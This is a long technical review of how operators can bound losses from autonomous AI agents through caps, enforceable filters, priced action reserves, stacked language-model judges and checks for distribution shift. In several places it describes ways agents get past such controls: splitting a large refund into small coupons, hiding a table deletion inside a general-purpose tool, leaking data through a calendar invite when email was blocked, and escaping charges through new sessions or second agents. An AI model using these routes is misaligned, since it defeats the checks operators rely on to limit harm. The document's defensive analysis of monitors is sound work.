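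Other caps are estimated from past losses. If losses are independent and come from the same source, the next one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding the largest of the previous n. Suppose, for example, that the largest of 49 past losses was $20,000. The next loss then has a 2% chance of exceeding $20,000, and the past losses don't limit by how much. If a loss above $20,000 could reach $1 million, the average loss per missed action could be as high as $39,600, almost twice the supposed cap.

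A contract can also cap what one party pays. If a missed commitment costs the invented company $1 million and its insurance pays at most $250,000, the insurer's loss is capped, but the company still loses at least $750,000. A clause limiting the company's liability to its customers would reduce the company's loss and leave the customers with the rest. Either limit can bound one party's loss if the contract is upheld in a dispute, but neither changes the total harm. The operator therefore has to state whose losses the bound covers.

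### Limits that a filter can enforce exactly

Ray proves which rules a filter can enforce exactly, meaning that it never lets a violation through and never changes a sequence of actions that would have obeyed the rule. Two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

1. Every violation shows in a finite history of actions.
2. A computer can decide whether any given history already contains a violation, using only the facts available to the filter.

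If both hold, the filter can keep a record of the actions the agent has carried out. When the agent proposes another, the filter checks whether adding it to the record would break the rule, and refuses it only if it would.

Ray's daily limit for each recipient meets both conditions, but it requires a trusted clock. If the agent could change the date, it could reset the total at any time.

By contrast, no filter can enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. However long the company has waited, the confirmation could still arrive, so no finite history proves a violation. The filter must allow the first payment, because a compliant agent would pay and then confirm. If the confirmation never comes, it is too late to take the payment back. An operator could instead limit the total of unconfirmed payments to $5,000. A filter can enforce this limit because it can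 check, before each payment goes out, whether the payment would exceed it.

Ray's ban on emailing personal information is a rule about meaning, and it fails the second condition because the filter has only a judge's opinion of what each message contains. The filter can enforce the judge's verdicts exactly, but it misses violations of the ban at the same rate as the judge. The same problem arises when the office agent writes commitments as free text. Software can add up the prices in a form, but it can't reliably work out the cost of a promise to "match any competitor".

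Ray also examines whether software can check a set of rules before deployment, for example to determine whether any sequence of actions could trigger them. No general method exists for rules that use two counters if the rules can raise the counters, lower them and test them for zero. A computer can always settle the question for a restricted class of rules whose counters only go up and have fixed limits, though it may take a very long search. This class includes payment caps and quotas.

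A limit that is enforced exactly can still allow large losses. With a daily limit of $5,000 for each recipient, a fraudster who controls 40 accounts can receive $200,000 a day. Ray's restricted class also allows overall quotas, but these must be high enough to cover ordinary payments. If the invented agent's 10,000 monthly payments average $200, the quota must be at least $2 million a month.

A limit on payments to accounts the company has never paid before could be much lower, perhaps $50,000 a month. It would matter most if the assumed exposure and miss rates were wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they are wrong, by any amount. With the limit, that chance would add at most $2,500 to the expected monthly loss from payments to new accounts. Without the limit, 10,000 payments of $5,000 could all go to new accounts, and the same 5% chance could add up to $2.5 million.

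### Seven classes and a shared reserve

Chen's *Insuring Every Action* combines fixed limits with estimated prices. Each of its seven action classes has a safe default, which the system can carry out instead of the proposed action.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | View an order | Carry out the action |
| Add data | Save an internal note | Carry out the action |
| Change data | Update an address | Record the proposed change without making it |
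| Destroy data | Delete a database table | Log the proposed deletion |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon | Carry out the action |
| Large payment | Issue a refund | Draft it for human approval |
| External commitment | Email a customer | Refer it to a human |

The contract fixes the boundary between small and large payments in advance. A larger remaining reserve doesn't raise that boundary, so a large refund cannot count as a small, pre-approved payment.

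In the four classes whose default differs from the proposed action, the system carries out an action only if the estimated extra loss plus a margin for error fits within the remaining reserve. When it does so, it permanently deducts that sum from the reserve, even if no loss follows.

The guarantee covers the total extra loss relative to the safe defaults over a run of up to T actions. If each price is high enough with probability at least 1 − α/T, then with probability at least 1 − α they are all high enough, in which case the total extra loss stays within the initial reserve.

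For 100 actions and α = 5%, each price must be high enough 99.95% of the time. If the margin came from conformal calibration, this would require at least 1,999 past cases. Chen assumes that the prices meet this condition and leaves a test on held-out data to future work. The deterministic software makes the accounting reproducible but doesn't ensure that the estimated prices are correct.

The guarantee also does not bound expected loss by itself, because it does not limit losses in the other 5% of runs. Suppose a reserve is $10,000 and the loss in a failed run could reach $1 million. The expected loss could then be almost $60,000, of which $50,000 comes from the failures. Bounding the expected loss still requires a hard limit on the total loss.

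Chen tested the system in four environments. The table gives the smallest reserve at which the system released half of the agents' authority, meaning half of the proposed actions that carried a price. In some environments, these actions were weighted by class and amount. The retail and airline runs come from τ-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents.

| Environment | Test material | Reserve that released half |
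|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 |
| Retail | 30 recorded runs | 576 |
| Airline | 30 recorded runs | 1,014 |
| Database | 360 replayed runs | 6,457 |

The database figure of 6,457 is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper puts it above 8,000, the largest reserve tested. That would make the range at least 28-fold instead of 22-fold. But the paper also reports that the system released up to 55% of authority within the reserves tested, which fits 6,457 better.

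The range mostly reflects how hard the most serious actions are to reverse. Deleting a database table has a price of about 6,400 units. With a reserve of 6,250, no database run included a destructive action, but with 6,500, 53% did. A small increase in the reserve can therefore permit a new kind of harm. The amounts depend on Chen's loss models, so an operator cannot use them to determine how much reserve a real business would need.

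### Large payments in small pieces

A cap on each payment does not limit the total if the agent can divide a large payment into many small ones. In Chen's test, the system refused a $500 refund because its price of 675 exceeded the reserve of 500. It released ten $50 coupons, which would have given away the same amount, because each counted as a small payment with a price of zero.

Chen fixed this by basing the price on the cumulative amount E within a defined group, such as one customer's payments over a set period. The total price is 1.5 × (E − 50) when E is above $50, and zero otherwise. Ten coupons now have a total price of 675, the same as the refund. If the system checked them one at a time, the first would add nothing to the total price and each later one would add 75, so it would release seven coupons, worth $350 in total, before refusing the eighth. Chen therefore also checked the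 whole bundle before any coupon went out.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves that splitting an action into smaller ones cannot lower the total price under this kind of rule. Each action is charged the price at the new cumulative amount minus the price at the old one. The intermediate prices cancel in the sum, so the total depends only on the starting and final amounts. The proof covers one observable group. An agent might still avoid the charge by opening a new session, using another legal entity or acting through a second agent, unless the rules combine the totals across them.

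Splitting a harmful action into smaller ones increases the number of harmful proposals, which breaks the assumption about exposure behind the bound on expected loss. A cumulative cap fixes this for payments, because the total cannot exceed the cap however many pieces there are. The cap must count every way money can leave, including coupons and credits.

The software also has to identify the action correctly. In another of Chen's tests, a database deletion was sent through a general-purpose tool. The system treated it as an external commitment, priced it at 230 instead of the 1,000 set for destroying data, and carried it out. After Chen made the software inspect the command inside the request, it priced the deletion correctly. The fix covers the command patterns in the test, but not every way to delete data.

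### Copies that fail together

A company might run 20 copies of the invented office agent, each with a $50,000 monthly limit on payments to new accounts. If one misleading invoice deceives all of them, the company could lose $1 million in a month. A single monthly limit of $50,000 shared by all 20 would cap that loss at $50,000.

The copies need one running total, and each must check it and reserve its amount in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies could both find a $50,000 limit unused and each pay out $30,000. Chen's system combines the check and the reservation in this way for agents that share a reserve. Agents at different companies usually have no common total, so their combined loss can be as high as the sum of all their limits.

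Failures that happen together may also cause larger losses each. *Dependent Defaults and Losses with Factor Copula Models* (2016) studies a model of 125 borrowers in which the lender loses either the full amount or nothing on each default, and half on average. The expected total loss rises in proportion to the number of defaults if the size of each loss is independent of the economy, but it approaches the maximum possible loss as defaults increase if the same economic factor influences both defaults and loss sizes.

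Repairing a record that the office agent has corrupted may cost at most $200 when staff are available and the backup works. But if 20 copies of the agent corrupt most of the database, staff may have to work overtime, and the agents may have damaged the backup too. Each repair could then cost more than $200, because the cap was only an estimate from ordinary conditions. A shared quota on edits and a backup that the agents cannot change would make the cap more credible, although the quota limits only the number of edits, not the cost of repairing each one.

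### Leaks, commitments and injuries

A company cannot recall leaked data, and the loss depends on what the recipients do with it. A cumulative quota can limit how many records leave the company, but one record might contain a password that gives access to everything else. The quota restores the bound only if the company can justify a maximum loss per record.

The cap also has to cover every channel through which data can leave. In Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence that removed dangerous tools reduced the measured attack success rate from 40% to 0%. In one run, however, the agent could not send an email, so it put the information in a calendar event and invited the attacker's address. The benchmark counted only emails, so it recorded a successful defence. Limiting what the agent can read is safer, since it cannot leak records it has never received. Chen's system has a separate budget for reading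 data, but Chen leaves pricing privacy losses to future work and treats full protection against data theft as out of scope.

Commitments to third parties vary more. Chen argues that no budget can price the reversal of another party's rights, but the airline experiment prices bookings, which belong to the class of external commitments. When the reserve rose from 500 to 750 units, the system started to allow bookings and the estimated loss jumped from about 25 to 356. A booking has a known fare, so its cost is much easier to estimate than that of an open-ended promise.

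The office agent's operator could restrict the agent to a quote form for one product, with a maximum quantity, an expiry date and no other promises. Suppose the product costs the company $100 to supply, the maximum quantity is 500, and the contract excludes damages for late delivery. A quote with a price of zero would then cost the company at most $50,000. Replacing the $1 million cap with this figure would reduce the invented bound for commitments from $10,000 to $500 a month, without any change to the judge. A cap on the total quantity across all open quotes would also limit the total loss. Neither cap works if the agent can still send customers free-text messages that a court might treat as binding.

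Losses from injury and death are harder still to cap, because payment afterwards does not undo the harm. An agent that orders machine parts might choose the wrong brake, and a quota of one order a month would not limit how many people that brake could hurt. An operator could bound the expected number of people injured instead of the expected dollar loss. Suppose the agent places 10 brake orders a month, with an exposure rate of 1 in 1,000, a 1% miss rate and at most four people at risk from each machine. The bound is then 0.0004 injured people a month. Converting this to dollars requires a value for an injury or a life, and a cumulative cap on payments would not limit the loss measured that way. The operator can limit the number of people at risk, or have a qualified person choose the brakes.

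## Independence between test cases, steps and filters

The bound on expected loss holds even if the agent's errors are not independent, because averages add either way. But operators often assume independence in related calculations. They may count 300 similar test cases as 300 separate pieces of evidence, calculate the chance of a miss in a long episode as if misses at different steps were independent, or multiply the miss rates of two filters that check the same action. The assumption matters little for steps, but for two filters that each miss 1% of harmful actions, it can make the combined miss rate look a hundred times lower than it is.

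### Test cases that resemble one another

Suppose the operator of the invented office agent writes 30 harmful quotes and has a language model produce ten versions of each, with different customers and wording. The filter blocks all 300. If the cases were independent, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be 1%. But a filter that catches one version of a quote will probably catch the other nine, so the extra versions add little evidence.

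The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. For n cases in groups of m, it is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between misses within a group. Each case shares part of its random variation with the m − 1 others in its group, which multiplies the variance of the measured miss rate by 1 + (m − 1)r. If r is 0.5, the 300 quotes are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55 independent cases. The upper limit then rises from 1% to 5.3%, and the invented agent's monthly bound for outside commitments rises from $10,000 to about $53,000. If r is 1, the 300 quotes are equivalent to only 30 independent cases.

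Using this number in the formula for the upper limit is an approximation, and it requires a value for r, which the operator cannot estimate from a test without any misses. It is safer to count one randomly chosen version of each quote. If the 30 original quotes are independent, 30 blocked cases support an upper limit of 9.5% whatever the value of r. Near copies also weaken conformal risk control, because the next harmful quote in real use will probably not be a version of any of the 30 and so is not exchangeable with the 300 cases. If the operator counts one version of each quote, the lowest target they can set is 1/31, or 3.2%, instead of 1/301, or 0.33%.

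Agent logs contain groups of related cases even if nobody writes variations on purpose. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step in an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so 300 labelled steps from 30 runs are not 300 independent cases. They list statistical methods that tolerate some dependence within a run, but nobody has yet extended these methods to runs of varying length that pass through several kinds of check.

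The same formula applies to the people or models that label the cases. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. With n and m both equal to 9, the formula gives 2.18 effective judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. If an operator used a panel like this to label commitments, a unanimous verdict of "harmless" would be much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions, and adding more models of the same kind would hardly strengthen it.

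### The chance of a miss in an episode

Let p be the chance that a harmful action gets past the filter at a given step, and H the number of steps in an episode. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is 1 − (1 − p)^H. By the union bound, this chance is at most Hp whether or not the steps are independent. Hp can overstate the chance because adding the probabilities for each step counts an episode with two misses twice.

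| Chance per step | 50 independent steps | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 92.3% | 100% |

The union bound and the calculation that assumes independence nearly agree when the total chance of a miss is small, which is the only case in which an operator would want to run the agent. If every step could be harmful, keeping the chance of a miss below 5% over 50 steps requires a filter miss rate of at most 0.1% by the union bound and 0.1025% under independence. Conformal risk control then needs at least 999 harmful cases for the first rate and 975 for the second. Assuming independence saves only 24 cases, which seems too few to justify having to defend the assumption.

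Information about exposure reduces the required number of test cases far more. If the agent makes at most one harmful proposal per episode on average, a 5% miss rate is enough to keep the chance of a miss below 5%, and the minimum falls to 19 cases. The operator would then have to justify the exposure figure instead.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies chains in which each step has its own verified error limit. The union bound holds for any such chain. Li also proves a slightly better bound, the product of the steps' success rates, under a condition weaker than independence. Each step's error limit must hold among the episodes in which every earlier step succeeded. Ordinary conformal calibration does not guarantee this, because it limits the average error over all episodes, and the episodes in which the early steps succeed might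 be unusually hard for a later one.

Li tested a two-step system in which a language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of an attack. Each step outputs a set of plausible labels and fails if the set omits the correct label. With a 5% error target per step, the union bound limits failures to at most 10% of episodes. The average failure rate over two data sets and six models was 7.3%. One combination reached 10.6%, which is within the normal variation between calibrations.

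### Why correlation helps a chain and hurts a stack

The office agent's steps form a chain, in which a miss at any step can cause a loss. Two filters that check the same quote form a stack, in which a harmful quote gets through only if both miss it. Positive correlation between failures makes it less likely that at least one step in the chain fails, but more likely that every filter in the stack fails. Li illustrates this with two components that each fail 5% of the time, using the average correlation measured in the traffic experiment.

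| | Independent | Correlation of 0.298 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 9.75% | 8.33% |
| Both fail | 0.25% | 1.67% |

The figures in each column add up to 10%, the sum of the two failure rates. When more failures coincide, they fall in fewer episodes, so the chance of at least one failure drops by 1.42 percentage points and the chance of a double failure rises by the same amount. This lowers the chain's failure rate by only 15%, but makes the stack's failure rate 6.7 times as high.

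The average number of failures is 0.1 in both columns, so correlation between steps does not change the expected loss when each miss causes its own loss. Correlation between filters raises the expected loss because it raises the miss rate of the stack.

For three or more steps, the correlations between pairs do not determine the chance that at least one step fails. In Li's example, three steps each fail half the time, and each pair fails together 27% of the time. In one version, none fail in 27% of episodes, two fail in 69% and all three fail in 4%, so the chance of at least one failure is 73%. In the other, none fail in 4%, one fails in 69% and all three fail in 27%, so the chance is 96%. Independent steps would give 87.5%, so a chain can fail more often than independent steps would, even when every pair has a small positive correlation.

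An operator who wants to use correlation to tighten the union bound also has to measure it. If two steps fail together in 1.67% of episodes, the operator needs to audit about 180 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one double failure. Li could certify a limit 13.7% tighter than the union bound with a large enough audit of whole episodes, but the result was worse than the union bound when there were too few. The tighter limit may be useful to a security team with plenty of data.

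### Bounds for three layers

Bensalem and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to agents with three layers of protection. The first checks the agent's plan against the user's intent and the relevant policies, the second checks whether current conditions allow the plan, and the third controls physical movement while the agent acts. Their running example is a service robot that visits residents in a care home. The layers check different things, so one cannot make up for another's failure, and the system is safe only if all three work.

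In an invented example, the layers work with probabilities p_U = 99%, p_O = 98% and p_F = 97%. The table gives the resulting probability that the system is safe.

| Calculation | Formula | Safe with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 | at least 94.0% |
| Independent layers | p_U × p_O × p_F | 94.1% |
| Chain rule | p_U × (p_O given that the first layer worked) × (p_F given that both earlier layers worked) | 96.1% |

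The worst-case bound adds the layers' failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3% to get 6%, as the union bound does for steps. The chain rule instead multiplies the rates at which each layer works when the earlier ones have worked, and it is exact whatever the dependence between layers. In the table, this rate is 98.5% for both the second and third layers, which would reduce the estimated failure rate to 3.9%, but only if the operator has enough data to support these two figures. The operator must estimate them from runs that got through the earlier layers, and any error passes into the result almost in full. Bensalem and colleagues favour the chain rule because its factors match the order in which the layers act, so a separate audit can check each one.

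They also give a pairwise version, which raises the worst-case bound by the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This version is wrong for three layers. Suppose all three fail together in 5% of runs and all three work in the rest. The worst-case bound is 3 × 95% − 2, or 85%. Adding 5% for each of the three pairs gives 100%, but the system is safe only 95% of the time. Li proves in general that subtracting every pair's overlap from the sum of the failure rates gives a lower limit on the chance of failure, but a safety guarantee needs an upper limit. A valid correction for three layers subtracts only two overlaps, for example those between the first and second layers and between the second and third. In the example, this gives the correct 95% chance that the system is safe.

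If all the layers rely on one language model, a single flaw in that model could make several layers fail at once. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that assuming independence then overestimates the "joint failure probability" and makes the bounds too cautious. This makes sense if "joint failure" means that at least one layer fails, and if the dependence is of a suitably strong positive kind. Applying the conclusion to two judges that check the same payment would be dangerous, because the failure that matters there is both judges missing a bad payment.

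### How much a second filter adds

If two filters have miss rates m₁ and m₂ on the same harmful actions, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the product people usually calculate. The second term can be much larger, because the product shrinks with the square of the miss rate, while the square root shrinks only in proportion to it. In the invented example, suppose the operator adds a second judge for outside commitments, and each judge misses 1% of harmful commitments.

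| Correlation | Missed by both | Monthly bound for commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | $100 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | $200 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | $1,090 |
| 0.4 | 0.41% | $4,060 |
| 1 | 1% | $10,000 |

A correlation of only 0.01 doubles the bound, and an operator would need an enormous test to detect it. At a correlation of 0.4, the second judge still cuts the bound by more than half, which may justify its cost, but this is far less than the hundredfold reduction calculated by multiplying the two judges' error rates.

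The second filter also adds false alarms. A harmless action goes ahead only if both filters allow it, so two filters that each block 1% of honest quotes may together block up to 2%.

### Common causes

Software engineers once hoped to make very reliable systems by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that programs written this way fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted program.

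Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If two programs each fail on one test in a thousand and their failures are independent, both should fail on about one test in a million. Knight and Leveson found far more coincident failures than independence predicts, including tests on which eight programs failed. Ganssle, the editor of *The Embedded Muse*, quotes them as rejecting a model based on independence at the 99% confidence level, a conclusion they limited to the particular problem that the students programmed. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately.

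The student programmers could make the same mistakes without copying one another because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee had shown mathematically in 1985 that differences in difficulty are enough to make separately written programs fail together.

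The same effect could occur with the invented office agent. Suppose every judge catches the same 98% of harmful quotes and has a 50% chance of missing each of the others. Each judge then misses 1% of harmful quotes. Two judges both miss 0.5% of them (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 50 times the product of their miss rates, even though neither judge influences the other.

In 1989, Littlewood and Miller modelled how programs developed by different methods fail together. When different cases are difficult for two filters, the share of cases that both miss equals the product of their miss rates plus the covariance between their difficulties. If quotes that are hard for one filter tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer cases than independent filters would. A rule that blocks any price below a fixed floor might complement a judge, because persuasive wording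 can fool the judge but has no effect on the rule.

Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that disables several safeguards. They often describe it with a beta factor, the probability that a failure from a common cause also disables the other safeguards. Suppose that half of one judge's misses come from causes that always affect the other judge too, such as an outdated price list that both receive. If the first judge misses 1% of harmful quotes, both judges miss at least 0.5% of them, however well they judge the rest.

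Measured correlation can also be an artefact of the test. Li at first found an average correlation of 0.78 between the two steps of the traffic system. The second step's labels were the first step's labels renamed, so a mistake in one step was almost automatically a mistake in the other. After Li gave the second step a separate task, the average fell to 0.30. The remaining correlation was about as strong when different models performed the two steps as when one model performed both, which suggests that it came from difficult cases.

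### A rule layer and four judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether the error rates of filters for agent actions multiply, as they would if the filters erred independently. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should be blocked, 379 are harmless and 180 call only for a warning. The five filters were a rule layer of 174 text patterns and four language-model judges, three of them Claude models from Anthropic and one recorded as GPT-5.5.

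Of the 560 actions that should be blocked, the rule layer missed 13.4% and the Claude Opus judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 1.4% of the actions, and they both missed 1.3%, or 7 actions. The Claude Haiku judge also missed 10.5%. If the two judges' errors were independent, both would miss about 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, the rule layer missed 12% and Haiku missed 49%.

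Yang summarises such results as a number of equivalent layers, which is how many independent filters of similar quality would have the same joint miss rate. If P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, the number is:

ln P / ln g

For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge adds roughly a third of what an independent one would add on this scale. For the rule layer and Opus, the figure is 2.06. The lowest possible value is 1 when the filters have equal miss rates and higher when their miss rates differ, because the stack is at least as good as its best filter, so Yang reports this minimum beside each result.

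Because the filters could also answer "review", Yang calculated every result twice, counting that answer first as a catch and then as a miss.

| Stack | Equivalent layers if "review" is a catch | Equivalent layers if "review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rule layer and four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

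Whether "review" counts as a catch matters most for the GPT-5.5 judge, which gave that answer for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a human stops all 47 and 9.8% if nobody stops any. Counting "review" as a catch reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in this judge's favour. For example, adding this judge to the three Claude judges seemed to catch 21 more harmful actions, but 8 of those were "review" answers. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so we can't tell from the study which count is right for a company that employs them.

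All five filters missed the same two actions. With "review" counted as a catch, the product of the five miss rates is about 4 in a million, so if the filters were independent, there would have been roughly a 1 in 500 chance that all five would miss even one of the 560 actions. The two observed misses give a joint miss rate of about 0.4%, about a thousand times the product. Two events are too few to estimate that rate precisely, but multiplying the individual miss rates clearly gives the wrong answer here.

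Using judges from different companies did not help much. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, and pairing it with the other judges gave 1.26 to 1.43 equivalent layers, about the same as pairs of Claude models. Bensalem and colleagues had expected some correlation to remain between different models, since these share much of their training data and read the same plan. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' excess joint misses came from difficult cases. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted "review".

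The median correlation between pairs of judges was 0.43 when "review" was counted as a miss. If the same correlation held for the office agent's two judges, each of which misses 1% of harmful commitments, adding the second judge would reduce the monthly bound from $10,000 to about $4,400. A rule layer might lower the bound more than a second judge would, provided it covers the right kind of harm.

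Lowering one filter's miss rate does not necessarily lower the miss rate of the whole stack. An additional set of rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting "review" as a miss, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

The result for rules and judges is encouraging but does not prove independence. Yang specified in advance how close to independence the results had to be, and none of the four pairs of a rule layer and a judge passed the test after correction for multiple comparisons. Yang also built the rule layer, tuned it on 300 of the actions, and patched it after it failed on some of the others. On 87 harmful actions from areas that the rules did not target, such as cloud systems, the rule layer missed 52.9%. At that rate, it would at best roughly halve the judge's misses, even if their errors were independent.

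Another team's collection of 558 risky shell commands gave a weaker result. Every filter missed most of them, and the pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. All the actions were fixed before testing, so the tests included no adaptive attacker, who could learn the rules and write an action that matches none of them.

### Testing the stack as a single filter

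Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, argue that tests of stacked safeguards often answer a different question from the one an operator asks. They distinguish three quantities, or estimands:

1. Behaviour-level co-vulnerability concerns whether an attacker can get the same kind of harm past each safeguard, using a different input for each.
2. Prompt-level co-failure concerns whether one input gets past both safeguards.
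3. The assembled-stack residual is the share of attacks that succeed against the complete system.

The formula with the correlation term describes how often both judges fail on the same prompt. Suppose one harmful quote fools the office agent's first judge, and a differently worded quote with the same harm fools the second. Both judges are then vulnerable to that harm, but each might catch the quote that fooled the other. The rate at which fixed quotes fool both judges also does not determine the stack's miss rate in use. If the first judge rejects a quote and explains why, the agent may rewrite it, and the second judge then receives a quote that was not in the test.

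Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards against attempts to make a language model give harmful answers. They could not distinguish the correlation between any pair's failures from the correlation between two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards. Much of the correlation reflected differences in how easy each kind of harm was to elicit. They conclude that diversity is a property of a particular combination of safeguards, attacker and model. Wherever the data were precise enough to compare, estimates of the attack success rate based on the separate safeguards were lower than the rate against the combined safeguards.

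An operator can avoid estimating correlation by testing the stack as one filter and counting a miss whenever a harmful action gets past all of it. Suppose the office agent's two judges each block the same 29 independent harmful quotes. The upper limit on each judge's miss rate is 9.8%. If we assume the judges miss independently, we can multiply the limits to get 0.96%, or about $9,600 a month for commitments. Without that assumption, we can only treat the stack as a single filter that caught 29 of 29, so the limit stays at 9.8% and the bound is about $98,000 a month.

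Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* also rejects subjective arguments for assuming independence in such software as too weak to make it an axiom. The invented operator needs a far less strict limit, so direct testing is still possible. Supporting a 1% limit takes 299 harmful quotes with no joint misses, the same number as for one judge, but the second judge makes that result easier to achieve. A filter with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the test, while a stack with a true joint miss rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

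## Distribution shift between testing and deployment

Catching 299 harmful quotes in a row is evidence about quotes like those in the test. In real use, the hypothetical office agent may make harmful proposals of other kinds, or make them more often. Statisticians call this difference between testing and deployment "distribution shift". It threatens the last of the bound's five premises, that the values established in testing still hold in deployment.

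### What can change

Some shifts raise the bound without changing the filter's miss rate. Suppose an outdated price list makes the agent propose ten harmful commitments a month instead of one, with the same mix of mistakes as before. The filter still misses 1% of them, but the exposure rate is ten times higher, so the bound for outside commitments rises from $10,000 to $100,000 a month. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers this type of change under the name label shift. The proportions of harmful and harmless cases change, but the mix of cases within each group stays the same. Retesting the filter on harmful cases would not reveal the problem, so the operator has to look for it in the agent's logs.

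Other shifts change what the harmful proposals look like. Suppose 20% of harmful commitments are now of a kind the filter misses half the time, and it still misses 1% of the rest. The miss rate is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%, or 10.8%, and the bound for commitments is $108,000 a month, although the agent proposes no more harm than before. In practice, Yang's rule layer missed harmful actions about four times as often in areas its rules did not target as in the main test.

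Updates to the software can cause either kind of shift or both. The examples in this table are invented.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of harm | An outdated price list spoils more quotes | Higher exposure rate |
| Kind of harm | Quotes start to include open-ended warranties | Higher miss rate |
| The agent's model | A new version writes more persuasive quotes | Either rate, or both |
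| The agent's tools | The agent can now sign leases | A new harm class with no tested values |
| The filter's model | The provider replaces the model behind the judge | New miss rate on the same proposals |
| What counts as harmful | A supplier raises its prices | Quotes that were harmless now lose money |

An operator may not know about some of these changes, particularly if an outside company supplies the judge and can update it without being asked. The filter itself can also cause a shift when the agent rewrites blocked proposals or an attacker looks for proposals that the filter allows.

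### Two limits on the new miss rate

Two simple inequalities limit how far a shift in the harmful proposals can raise the miss rate of a fixed filter. The first uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that testing and deployment give to any set of cases:

Miss rate in deployment ≤ miss rate in testing + total variation distance

The proof is that the harmful proposals the filter misses are one such set, so their probability cannot differ by more than the distance. The second inequality applies if no harmful case is more than w times likelier in deployment than in testing:

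Miss rate in deployment ≤ w × miss rate in testing

If each case that the filter misses is at most w times as likely in deployment as in testing, then the total probability of these cases in deployment is also at most w times their total in testing.

The table shows both applied to the invented shift towards warranties. In every row, the new kind makes up 20% of harmful commitments in deployment, and the filter misses half of the new kind and 1% of the rest, so the true miss rate is 10.8%.

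| Share of the new kind in testing | Miss rate in testing | Limit from the distance | Limit from w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 21.0% | None |
| 1% | 1.5% | 20.5% | 29.8% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 13.8% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 15.9% | 11.8% |

If the test contains no case of the new kind, w is infinite and the second inequality gives no limit. If the test contains some, its limit falls as the filter improves. The other limit can never fall below the distance, so a distance of 2% adds $20,000 a month to the bound for commitments however well the filter did in the test, much as 2% of unrecognised harm did.

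Both numbers are hard to verify because they describe the harmful proposals that the agent will make in deployment, and the office agent makes about one harmful commitment a month. To show with 95% confidence that untested kinds make up at most 2% of harmful commitments, the operator would need 149 from real use, all of kinds already tested, which would take more than 12 years to collect. The operator could then run the filter on those 149 commitments and, if it caught them all, get a 2% limit on the miss rate directly.

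Training a classifier to tell test cases from deployment cases can help an operator show that the distance between the two distributions is large. The difference between the classifier's hit rate and its false-alarm rate is a lower limit on that distance. If the classifier fails, the distance isn't necessarily small, because a better classifier might succeed.

The kind of case whose share grows the most alone determines w, even if it is rare. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group of cases is about 21 times likelier in deployment and all other cases are about 0.99 times as likely. These ratios imply that the group grows from well under 0.1% of cases to about 1%. Under any guarantee that scales with the largest ratio, the calibration set is then effectively 21 times smaller, so 299 harmful quotes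 would count as about 14.

### Reweighting the test cases

Weighted conformal methods use the ratio for each case instead of only the largest. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration score in proportion to how much likelier that case is in deployment than in testing. The usual average guarantee then holds for deployment cases.

Suppose the office agent's operator has 100 harmful quotes, 90 without a warranty and 10 with one. In deployment, half of the harmful quotes will have a warranty. Each quote without a warranty therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each quote with one gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weights in each group add up to 50, so the two groups count equally and the total is still 100.

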